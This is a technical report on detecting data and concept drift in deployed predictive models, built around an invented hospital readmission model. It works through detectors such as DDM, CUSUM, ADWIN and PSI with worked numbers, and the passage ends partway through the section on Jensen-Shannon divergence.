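# Detecting drift in deployed machine-learning models: methods, metrics and the limits of simulated evaluation

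## What drift is and what a monitor can see

A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from recorded information about a case. Engineers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes and then apply it to new ones, so its accuracy depends on the new cases resembling the old. Drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of the model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. A drift detector is a statistical procedure that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would readily explain.

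Suppose a hospital discharges 200 patients a month. On the day each patient leaves, a model uses age, diagnoses, blood results and earlier admissions to predict whether the patient will be back within 30 days, and nurses phone the patients it flags as likely to return. The model is wrong about 10% of patients, or about 20 a month, including both flagged patients who don't return and unflagged patients who do. Real hospitals run such models. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed one of them, LACE+, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for just over four years. This report covers predictive models like these, whose predictions can be checked against what later happens. Systems that generate text or images need other methods, because they usually have no single true outcome to check against.

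### What can change

Write x for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome, readmitted or not. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes which patients the hospital discharges. P(y|x) is the chance that a patient with a given record comes back. Lu, Liu and colleagues sort drift in *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) by whether P(x), P(y|x) or both change, and note that in many applications the two change together.

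Suppose the hospital opens a hip-replacement unit. Its discharged patients are now older on average, but an 80-year-old with a given record is as likely to return as before. This is covariate shift, because P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not.

Suppose instead that the hospital starts sending nurses to the homes of patients with heart failure. The same kinds of patients leave with the same kinds of records, but fewer of them come back. This is concept drift, because the same input now calls for a different prediction. If these patients make up 40 of the 200 monthly discharges, and the model's error rate rises from 10% to 40% among them but stays at 10% for the other 160, its errors rise from 20 a month to 32. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) calls such a partial change subconcept drift and gives the example of a new form of fraud that appears while older forms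 continue. Concept drift can also occur when people change how they assign labels. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a chest X-ray pattern that might have been labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

The outcome rate, P(y), can also change, but only if P(x) or P(y|x) does, as Webb and colleagues point out. It may rise because the hospital discharges frailer patients or because similar patients return more often. The change is called label shift if P(x|y), the profile of patients with a given outcome, stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses diagnosis as an example. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic can make an illness more common without changing its symptoms.

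Suppose a winter outbreak lifts the readmission rate from 20% to 30% and the readmitted patients have the same profile as before. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds of returning rise by a factor of (0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.20/0.80), or about 1.7. A patient whose risk was 40% now has a risk of 53%, but a model that still predicts 40% and flags only patients above 50% will miss this case. Label shift therefore changes P(y|x) as well, but by multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor, and *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends correcting the predicted probabilities with the same rule instead of building a new model. This correction assumes a fixed profile, which is a strong assumption for readmission. Webb and colleagues doubt that it suits many real tasks, where some inputs cause the outcome, some result from it and others merely share a cause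 with it.

When performance has fallen, an analyst may want to know how much of the drop came from a change in P(x) and how much from a change in P(y|x). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) estimates each part by holding one distribution fixed while the other varies. The comparison works only for inputs that occur in both periods. If the hospital discharged no hip patients in the earlier period, it has no baseline readmission rate for them.

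Drift terminology varies considerably between papers. Lu and colleagues and Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the effect of changing inputs on a model's performance. From here on, this report uses the term in the narrower sense of a change in P(y|x).

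### How fast it changes

Drift is abrupt when one distribution replaces another at once, as when a new discharge policy takes effect on 1 March. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a time, and the new one supplies a growing share of cases. This would occur if a hospital moved its wards to the new policy one at a time. Incremental drift consists of many small steps, without two distinct distributions coexisting at any point. An ageing population is a typical example. At the Australian hospital that Williams and colleagues studied, the mean age of emergency patients rose by 1.7 years over six years. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, as winter respiratory infections do.

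These definitions come from *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), except for recurrence, which comes from *CaDrift* (2026), a paper that presents a program for generating drifting data. Webb and colleagues, by contrast, call the mixture of old and new "probabilistic drift", and call drift gradual if the distribution never moves by more than a set amount within a short period. Results for "gradual drift" in two papers may therefore concern different processes.

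The distinction affects how useful an alarm is. A monitor that uses summer data as its baseline may well raise an alarm every winter, when the hospital needs a seasonal adjustment rather than a new model.

### Harmless drift and broken feeds

A change in P(x) does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose the model errs on 5% of short-stay patients and 25% of long-stay patients, and long stays make up a quarter of discharges. The overall error rate is then 10%. If the long-stay share doubles, the error rate rises to 15%. If the hospital instead replaces knee patients with hip patients within the short-stay group, and the model errs on 5% of both, the rate stays at 10% even if the new patients look very different.

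*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. Let r be the frequency of a given kind of case in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data, where a case includes its outcome. The rise in the error rate equals the average over the old data of (r − 1) × e, where e is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Cases the model gets right contribute zero, so the error rate depends only on how common the cases it gets wrong become. On one of the paper's 14 datasets, which concerns readmission of diabetes patients, three distance measures that need no outcomes separated shifted batches from unshifted ones perfectly. Yet the model was 2.34 percentage points more accurate on the shifted data, so an alarm based on those measures would have correctly signalled drift but wrongly suggested that the model had become less accurate.

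Whether a model's performance has held up also depends on the measure. Williams and colleagues ran a hospital-admission model on six years of records. The mix of presenting complaints differed strongly from the training data in all but one quarter. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who is admitted above one who is not, averaged 0.875, against 0.860 at the start. Its calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, got worse, with the average gap rising from 0.012 to 0.047. This would affect a ward manager who adds up the probabilities to plan beds, but not a clinician who uses only the ranking. The records cannot establish that changing inputs alone were responsible, because P(y|x) may also have changed over the same years.

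Faults in the data supply can also cause drift. Suppose the hospital's laboratory switches its creatinine results from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, so that the numbers become about 88 times larger. The old relation between the recorded value and readmission no longer holds. This meets the definition of drift, but the patients have not changed, and the remedy is to convert the units. Retraining on a mixture of the two units would only hide the fault. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) observes that failed processing jobs and real trends both appear as changes in distribution, and that neither the source of a change nor its size shows whether anyone needs to act. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reported sharp losses of performance from missing or corrupted data and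 worried less about slow, natural drift.

Such faults can matter more than the passage of time. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared an infection-risk model's performance on live hospital data from July 2020 to June 2021 with its performance on the previous year's records. The model's Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities (lower is better), worsened from 0.163 to 0.189. Its AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, a difference well within sampling error. Although the live data came from the pandemic, the researchers traced most of the gap to differences between the live data feed and the research database used to build the model.

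A hospital can also create drift by changing how it uses a model. During its first year at Vanderbilt, a suicide-risk model flagged a median of 19 patients for each true case it found. From February 2021 onward, the median was 136. Davis and colleagues found that the centre had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients; in the original group the figure was only 22.

### The monitoring loop

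A monitor for the invented hospital, watching errors, would run as follows.

1. The hospital chooses a reference window, the body of past data that it treats as normal. Here that is last year's 2,400 discharges, with their 10% error rate.
2. It collects new data, the latest month's 200 discharges.
3. It reduces the comparison to a single number, the test statistic. Here the number of errors in the month will do. For inputs it might be a distance between the old and new age distributions.
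4. It sets a threshold. If nothing has changed, the count averages 20 with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), about 4.2. A threshold of 29 errors gives a chance crossing in roughly 3% of months, or once in three years.
5. A count of 29 or more raises an alarm.
6. Someone investigates: is it the feed, the patients, the care, or bad luck?
7. The hospital responds, or decides not to.

Lu and colleagues describe steps 1 to 4 in similar terms, with an optional stage that condenses the data before the comparison. They stress that the number from step 3 is meaningless without a statistical test, because nobody can tell whether it reflects change or noise. Even a good threshold can miss a real change in some months. After the heart-failure programme begins, the expected monthly count is 32, but the count reaches the threshold of 29 in only about three months out of four.

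Finding the cause of a change can be harder than detecting it. Davis and colleagues tracked the monthly ratio of observed to expected readmissions for LACE+. The ratio fluctuated without a trend for two and a half years, and may have begun to fall in the last year. A fall could mean that the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the model's probabilities were out of date. The ratio would look the same in either case, but the two explanations call for opposite responses.

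*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions repairing the data pipeline and retraining the model as responses to drift, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds returning to an earlier version. A hospital might also recalibrate the probabilities or suspend the tool. Monitoring can make patients safer only if an alarm leads to a response.

### Which signals arrive when

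The loop above requires the hospital to know the model's errors, which it doesn't at first. A label is the true outcome for a case, and label delay is the time between the prediction and the label's arrival. If a patient who leaves on 1 March is readmitted on 4 March, the label arrives after three days, but if the patient stays well, the hospital must wait until 31 March to confirm that there was no readmission. The earliest labels are therefore all readmissions, and an error rate computed too soon uses an unrepresentative sample. The labels for March's discharges are complete only on 30 April. If the heart-failure programme began on 1 March, the hospital gets its first full count of errors after the model has scored some 400 patients and made about 24 more errors than usual.

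Some labels never arrive. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives every case a label arrival time, which can be infinite, and a monitor can use only the labels that have already arrived. A missing readmission is worse because the case is counted as a success. Davis and colleagues note that this can happen with LACE+ when a patient returns to a different hospital and the first hospital has no record of it.

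Thirty days is a short wait for labels compared with other fields. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a "blind period", in which an institution has only indirect evidence of how its model is performing. The wait can also outlast a test. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an error-based detector that received labels a month late never fired within the simulated window.

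On the day of discharge, the hospital has only the inputs and predictions, which give it the age mix, the share of missing blood results, the spread of risk scores and the proportion of patients flagged. It can measure errors and calibration only later, once outcomes are known. A direct test of the outcome rate must also wait. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), this test needs labels from both periods, though fewer than a test for concept drift.

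The two invented changes at the hospital illustrate why inputs alone cannot reveal every drift. The hip unit shows up in the inputs within weeks but may do no harm. The heart-failure programme adds 12 errors a month, yet the early signals stay flat because the patients and their scores look the same as before.

People also usually don't know when a real drift began, which makes it hard to score a detector on real data, so much of the evidence is in some sense simulated. Here, "simulated" covers four kinds of evidence. A generated stream is data that a program produces with drift at a known point. Injected drift is an artificial change that researchers make in real data, which Cerqueira and colleagues call "drift simulation". Replay is a run through historical records in time order, which Williams and colleagues call a "prospective simulation". In silent deployment, a model scores live cases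 but staff never see the scores, as in the study by Ötles and colleagues. The text specifies the kind wherever the difference affects a result.

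## Detecting drift when outcomes are known

Once the hospital knows which patients came back, it can record each prediction as 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. Detectors that use outcomes look for a rise in the frequency of 1s. They don't need access to the model's inputs or inner workings, so the same detector can monitor any model. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) treats detection as one-sided, because only a loss of performance calls for action.

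Suppose the readmission model's error rate rises overnight from 10% to 20%, a larger change than the rise to 16% caused by the heart-failure programme. Each detector's delay is measured in patients with known outcomes, so the 30-day wait for labels must be added to it.

### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After the i-th patient, it computes the error rate so far, p_i, and the standard deviation of that rate:

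s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

It also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i at the point where their sum was lowest. Two rules follow:

- Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- Alarm: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

After 1,000 patients and 100 errors, p_i is 0.1 and s_i is √(0.09/1,000), or 0.0095. If this is the lowest point so far, the alarm level is 0.1285. The next n patients bring 0.2n errors on average, so the running error rate becomes (100 + 0.2n)/(1,000 + n). At n = 240, the rate is 148/1,240, or 0.1194. Adding the new s_i of 0.0092 gives 0.1286, just over the alarm level. The alarm comes after roughly 240 patients, or five weeks of discharges. A real sequence of errors would cross the alarm level somewhat earlier or later than this average.

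If the model had run for 10,000 patients before the change, the alarm level would be lower, at 0.1 + 3 × 0.003 = 0.109, but each new error would move the running rate much less. The alarm would come roughly 640 patients after the change, when the rate is 1,128/10,640 = 0.1060 and s_i is 0.0030. A longer record of good performance makes DDM slower, with a delay that grows roughly as the square root of the record's length. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) makes the same criticism. RDDM, a variant included in Khan and Sadaoui's survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), discards old cases to limit the problem.

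DDM also gives the hospital no control over false alarms. Gama and colleagues associate the three-standard-deviation rule with 99% confidence, but that figure applies to a single comparison, and DDM makes one after every patient. A lucky start can also cause a false alarm. Suppose DDM begins comparing after 30 patients, the minimum for its normal approximation. A model with a 10% error rate has a 4% chance of being right about all of the first 31 patients. If it is, both stored values are zero and the next error sets off an alarm.

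Gama and colleagues designed DDM for a model that keeps learning, whose error rate should fall as cases accumulate. After an alarm, they train a new model on the cases since the warning. In the first example, the warning comes after about 106 patients and the alarm after 240, leaving about 130 patients for training. At a 20% readmission rate, only about 26 of them were readmitted, which is far too few to train a model with many inputs. The hospital would need another response.

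A later variant, EDDM, tracks the distance between successive errors instead of their number. It adds the average distance to twice the standard deviation of the distances, and raises an alarm when the sum falls below 90% of its highest value. Khan and Sadaoui recommend it over DDM for gradual changes but warn that noise can trigger it. For example, at the hospital's 10% error rate, errors are ten patients apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. After 100 errors, the average distance still has a standard error of nearly 10%, so chance alone can easily produce a fall large enough to trigger an alarm.

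### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence for a change and returns to zero whenever the evidence runs the other way. E. S. Page introduced it for industrial quality control in 1954. In its likelihood-ratio form, the hospital first names the error rate it considers normal, here 10%, and one it wants to detect quickly, here 20%. Each patient then contributes the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at 20% than at 10%:

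- An error adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693.
- A correct prediction subtracts 0.118, because ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118.

If w_i is the contribution of patient i, the update rule is

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + w_i)

and the alarm comes when S_i reaches a threshold h. While the error rate is 10%, the average contribution is −0.037, so S keeps returning to zero. At 20% the average is 0.2 × 0.6931 − 0.8 × 0.1178 = 0.0444. With h = 9.21, the alarm comes after about 9.21/0.0444, or 207 patients. The length of the earlier record makes no difference, because the baseline is fixed.

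The threshold h is the natural logarithm of 10,000. Each time S returns to zero, a new run of evidence begins. As long as the error rate stays at 10%, the chance that any one run reaches h is at most e^(−h), or 1 in 10,000. Every run covers at least one patient, so false alarms are at least 10,000 patients apart on average, which is just over four years of discharges. This bound is very cautious. Nine runs in ten end with their first patient, and the average run lasts about three patients. When both facts are taken into account, the true average gap between false alarms is above 140,000 patients. A threshold of 6.6 would still keep the average gap above 10,000 patients and would cut the detection delay to about 150 patients.

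With the original threshold, the alarm comes about two months after the change, because the hospital takes about a month to discharge 207 patients and then waits 30 days for the last of their labels. By then the model has scored about 400 patients and made about 40 more errors than usual.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. A CUSUM designed for a rise in the error rate from 10% to 16% needs about 530 patients at the same threshold. The hospital also has to decide in advance how large a change matters. In the version designed for a rise to 20%, patients' contributions to S average zero when the error rate is 14.5%. If the rate rises only to 13%, S still tends to fall, and an alarm could take years.

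In the drift literature, "Page-Hinkley test" usually means a closely related procedure. It sums X_i − μ₀ − K over patients, where X_i is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, μ₀ is the normal error rate and K is an allowance for noise. It raises an alarm when the sum rises above its lowest value so far by more than a threshold. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM that resets at zero. Quality engineers set K to half the change they want to detect, here 0.05. An error then adds 0.85 and a correct prediction subtracts 0.15, almost the same ratio as in the likelihood-ratio version.

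The practical difference is how μ₀ is chosen. Franck and colleagues note that quality engineers take it from a target or a preliminary set of data, whereas drift researchers mostly use the average of all observations so far, including the latest. That average rises with the error rate. After 1,000 patients at 10% error and another 1,000 at 20%, it is 15%, and the expected contribution to the sum is 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0. The sum then tends to fall, so a detector that hasn't raised an alarm by that point probably never will. Some software adds a forgetting factor that gives recent data more weight, but Franck and colleagues found it unclear how the factor should enter the calculation.

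### Control charts

CUSUM is a kind of control chart, which plots a statistic over time with limits that mark unusual values. The hospital's monthly error count, with its threshold of 29, is the simplest kind. If the error rate doubles, the count averages 40 and has about a 98% chance of reaching 29 in the first full month. The chart is much worse at detecting a small, lasting change, because the count restarts each month. If the error rate rose to 12%, the count would reach 29 in only about one month in six.

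An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) carries information forward but gives old cases less weight. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, apply it to a model's errors:

Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_{t−1} + λX_t

The chart raises an alarm when Z_t exceeds the long-run error rate by more than L standard deviations of Z. Ross and colleagues use λ = 0.2, which gives the chart a very short memory. At a 10% error rate, the standard deviation of Z settles at 0.1. If Z starts at 0.1, one error raises it to 0.28, a second in a row to 0.42 and a third to 0.54.

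Their main aim was to let the user choose the false alarm rate, which most drift detectors of the time didn't allow. Without a known rate, a user who gets five alarms can't tell whether any of them is real. They show that with the same settings, a rival method that compares two classifiers produced one false alarm per 600 cases on one generated stream and one per 285 on another.

For their own chart, Ross and colleagues used simulation to find the value of L that gives a chosen rate of false alarms, then fitted formulas so that software can calculate it. At a 10% error rate, their formula for one false alarm per 400 cases gives L = 3.36, which puts the alarm level at 0.44. Their printed formula for one per 1,000 gives L = 1.91, which can't be right because rarer false alarms require a higher limit. Anyone who uses the chart should recompute L by simulation. Even at one false alarm per 400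 patients, this hospital would have one every two months.

### Detectors that compare windows: ADWIN and HDDM

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", needs neither a fixed baseline nor a target error rate. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and considers the ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the older part and signals a change. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. The basic threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value:

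ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here δ caps the chance of a false signal at each step. With δ = 0.002, the doubled error rate crosses this threshold after about 4,200 patients if 1,000 came before the change, and after about 920 if 10,000 did. The delays are long because the inequality allows for the most variable errors possible, which would be those of a model that is wrong half the time. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore also gave a threshold that uses the observed variance σ²:

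ε = √(2σ²A/m) + 2A/(3m), where A = ln(2 ln(n)/δ)

This cuts the delays to about 450 and 285 patients.

Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2015), in *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds*, apply the same inequality in a family of detectors called HDDM. The version for abrupt changes, HDDM_A, compares cases before and after a single cut point. According to MathWorks' *HoeffdingDriftDetectionMethod*, a software manual page, the cut point moves forward whenever the overall error rate plus its Hoeffding margin falls to or below the value stored at the last cut. It therefore keeps moving while the model performs steadily, and stays put once errors rise. The alarm comes when the error rate after the cut exceeds the rate before it by

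ε = √((1/n + 1/m) × ln(1/α)/2)

where n and m are now the numbers of cases before and after the cut. With α = 0.001, the default in scikit-multiflow's documentation for HDDM_A, the doubled error rate triggers an alarm after about 530 patients if 1,000 came before the change, and after about 360 if 10,000 did. The same software signals improvements as well as deteriorations unless the user turns that option off.

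| Detector | Delay after 1,000 patients at 10% error | Delay after 10,000 patients at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 240 | 640 |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.21 | 207 | 207 |
| ADWIN, observed variance | 450 | 285 |
| HDDM_A | 530 | 360 |

These delays are measured in patients with known outcomes after the error rate jumps to 20%. They show that a long record of earlier cases slows DDM, which averages new cases with old ones, but speeds up ADWIN and HDDM_A, which compare new cases with old ones. The delays can't be used to rank the detectors, because their false alarm rates differ and the CUSUM starts with the correct error rates for before and after the jump.

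For gradual changes, Frías-Blanco and colleagues offer HDDM_W, which compares two exponentially weighted averages. Their supplemental material derives the margin by which the averages must differ, which depends on λ/(2 − λ) for each average once many cases have arrived. At scikit-multiflow's defaults of λ = 0.05 and α = 0.001, the margin is 0.42, a gap that a rise from 10% to 20% will rarely produce. Lowering λ below about 0.003 would bring the margin under 0.10, but the detector would then average over several hundred patients and react more slowly.

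### Monitoring calibration

An error count depends on a yes-or-no decision, so it can miss a change in risk. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of readmission for 50 patients and a 20% risk for another 50, and flags only the first group. If the predictions are accurate, 20 flagged patients are not readmitted and 10 unflagged patients are, for a total of 30 errors. If the true risks then rise to 70% and 30%, there are 15 errors in each group. The total is still 30, although readmissions have risen from 40 to 50.

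Checking the model's calibration would reveal this change. The simplest check divides observed readmissions by expected ones, here 50/40 = 1.25. A finer check fits a line relating actual log-odds to predicted log-odds. An intercept of 0 means that the predictions are neither too high nor too low overall, and a slope of 1 means that they are neither too extreme nor too moderate.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that calibration often deteriorates first. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) followed seven kinds of model on admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals. All of them continued to rank patients well, but their calibration got worse, and they increasingly overstated risk as event rates fell. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* isolates the effect of a changing event rate in simulated patients. The intercept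 of a model that was not updated moved further from 0 at each prediction time, but the model still ranked patients as well as regularly updated models did. Better care can also worsen calibration. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites EuroSCORE, a model of risk in heart surgery that soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved.

Franck and colleagues turn calibration into a CUSUM. They compare the model's probability x with an altered one:

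g(x) = δx^γ/(δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

In this formula, δ multiplies the odds and γ stretches or compresses them. If both equal 1, the prediction is unchanged. To watch for a doubling of the odds, the hospital sets δ = 2 and γ = 1. A predicted risk of 20% then becomes 33%. If that patient is readmitted, the sum rises by ln(0.333/0.2) = 0.51, and if not, it falls by 0.18. For a patient with a predicted risk of 60%, the altered risk is 75%, so the sum rises by only 0.22 with a readmission and falls by 0.47 without one. A readmission therefore raises the sum more when the predicted risk was lower. An influx of frailer patients shouldn't trigger an alarm as long as the model predicts their higher risk correctly.

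The alarm level has to change with the mix of predicted risks. At each step, Franck and colleagues simulate thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the predictions are right, and set the level to give a fixed probability of a false alarm. In a test on generated data with that probability at 0.005, false alarms came about 234 cases apart on average, and the chart took an average of 37 cases to detect a doubling of the odds. At 200 discharges a month, this setting would produce a false alarm nearly every month, so the hospital would have to choose a smaller probability and detect real changes more slowly.

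### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat errors as independent. Hospital errors often cluster, because one faulty laboratory feed affects many patients and some patients are discharged several times. Suppose patients fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same group. The variance of the monthly count then almost doubles, and its standard deviation rises from 4.2 to 5.8. The count reaches 29 by chance in about 7% of months instead of 3%, so false alarms come about every 14 months instead of every three years. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't solve this problem because it also requires independence, although it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

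An accurate baseline matters most for CUSUM. If the hospital sets the baseline at 10% but the true stable rate is 15%, S climbs on average and raises alarms even though nothing has changed. Last year's 2,400 discharges are enough to avoid this, because they estimate a 10% rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. A new hospital with 100 past cases could estimate the same rate only to within about six points. DDM and the EWMA chart of Ross and colleagues estimate the baseline as they go, but cases from after a change distort the estimate.

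Using the model can also distort the error count. If a nurse phones a flagged patient and prevents a readmission, the prediction is recorded as wrong. A more effective phone service would therefore increase the error count, and any detector in this family would register the increase as deterioration in the model.

Ross and colleagues, like most researchers on data streams, assume that the label arrives immediately after the prediction. At the hospital, readmissions become known before successful discharges do, so a detector that processes labels as they arrive will count too many errors among unflagged patients when it starts, or whenever discharges increase. The hospital can avoid this by holding every result until day 30 and processing patients in order of discharge, but then even the fastest detector will be a month late. Cerqueira and colleagues consider performance monitoring impractical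 when labels take a long time to arrive, as they do in consumer credit.

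## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

Until outcomes arrive, the hospital can compare new records with old ones, monitor the model's predictions, or estimate its accuracy. Each approach relies on an assumption that links what it measures to errors nobody can count yet. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, monitoring inputs or predictions assumes that a change in either indicates a potential loss of performance. This assumption fails for the heart-failure programme, which adds errors without changing the inputs or the predictions.

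### Comparing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of a single numerical input in two sets of data. For every value x, it takes the share of recent patients at or below x, F_new(x), and the same share in the reference window, F_old(x). The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

With N recent and M reference patients, D exceeds 1.36 × √(1/N + 1/M) by chance alone about 5% of the time. For a month of 200 discharges compared with last year's 2,400, this limit is 0.10. If 60% of last year's patients were under 70, but only 48% of patients in the hip unit's first month are, D is at least 0.12 and the test raises an alarm.

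Most models have many inputs, and testing each one makes a false alarm more likely. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will raise a false alarm in about half of all months. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.36% for each and raises the limit for D to 0.13. The hospital would then miss the change in age if the largest gap was 0.12.

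The limit also assumes a continuous input. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) points out that for grouped data, such as risk grades, the correct limit depends on the reference distribution, so software has to calculate it separately for each input.

The Population Stability Index (PSI), which banks use widely, is designed for grouped data. It divides an input into B bins and compares the share of recent cases in each bin, p_i, with the share of reference cases, q_i:

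PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i/q_i)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Here is the calculation for the ages of 200 patients in the hip unit's third month:

| Age | Last year | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 45–59 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 60–69 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 70–79 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
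| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

The usual thresholds for PSI go back to Edward Lewis's *An Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994), the earliest reference to PSI that Potgieter and colleagues found. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. *Metric Hub* (2026) gives a stricter upper limit of 0.2, citing works from 2017 and 2024, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes 0.2 as the typical threshold in financial services. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use such limits without reference to error rates. The limits also don't adjust for the number of cases, which has a large effect on PSI.

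### PSI when nothing has changed

Even if the new patients come from the same population as the old, their shares will differ a little by chance, so PSI will be above zero. For small differences, ln(p_i/q_i) is close to (p_i − q_i)/q_i. PSI is then close to Σ (p_i − q_i)²/q_i, the basis of Pearson's chi-square test, and without drift it behaves roughly like

(1/N + 1/M) × a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom

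Such a variable has a mean of B − 1 and a variance of 2(B − 1). One degree of freedom is lost because the shares must sum to 100%.

With ten bins, a batch of 50 patients and a reference window so large that 1/M is negligible, the mean PSI without drift is 9/50 = 0.18, just under the customary threshold of 0.2. PSI exceeds that threshold when the chi-square value is above 0.2 × 50 = 10, which happens by chance about 35% of the time. A hospital that checked one input on every 50 patients, or about once a week, would have about 18 false alarms a year. With 100 patients per batch, the probability of a false alarm falls to 1.8%, and with 200 it is below 1 in 100,000.

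The threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate therefore depends on the batch size. For ten bins and the hospital's reference window of 2,400, it is 0.35 for a batch of 50 and 0.09 for a batch of 200. In the age example, which has five bins, a PSI of 0.135 or more would occur by chance in about one month in 20,000 with 200 patients a month, so the ages have almost certainly changed. With 40 patients a month, it would occur in about one month in four.

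The approximation fails when bins are sparse. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, require at least five expected cases in every bin, and preferably ten. A batch of 50 cases in ten equal bins barely meets the minimum. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case a million times and found that PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of batches without drift, whereas the chi-square formula gives about 19%. With 100 cases, the simulated rate was 0.9% and the formula gives 0.3%. The formula's 35% figure for a threshold of 0.2 is therefore probably a little too low.

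An empty bin causes a bigger problem, because the logarithm makes PSI infinite. With 50 patients in ten equal bins, about 5% of batches have an empty bin. Potgieter and colleagues leave empty bins out of the sum. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 would add 0.69 to PSI from that bin alone, far more than the customary thresholds. Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest merging neighbouring bins or using a permutation test. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how to simulate the threshold instead: draw many batches of the right size from the reference shares, compute PSI for each, and take the value that only 5% of them exceed.

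Even with a better threshold, PSI can miss drift in small batches. Karasan and Hekimoğlu tested PSI with the chi-square threshold on pairs of simulated samples whose means differed by a quarter of a standard deviation. PSI detected the difference 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample, about half the time with 200 in one and 1,000 in the other, and 96% of the time with 1,000 in each.

In very large batches, by contrast, a significance test will flag changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerated amount, δ. They use the Pearson sum instead of PSI and set the alarm limit at the largest value that changes within δ are likely to produce. However, they recommend making δ a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the batch grows. With five equal bins and the multiplier of 0.7 from their examples, δ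 is 4 percentage points for 50 cases but only 0.3 points for 10,000. A hospital that knows how large a change matters would do better to set δ directly.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, a_i = (p_i + q_i)/2:

JS = ½ Σ [p_i × ln(p_i/a_i) + q_i × ln(q_i/a_i)]

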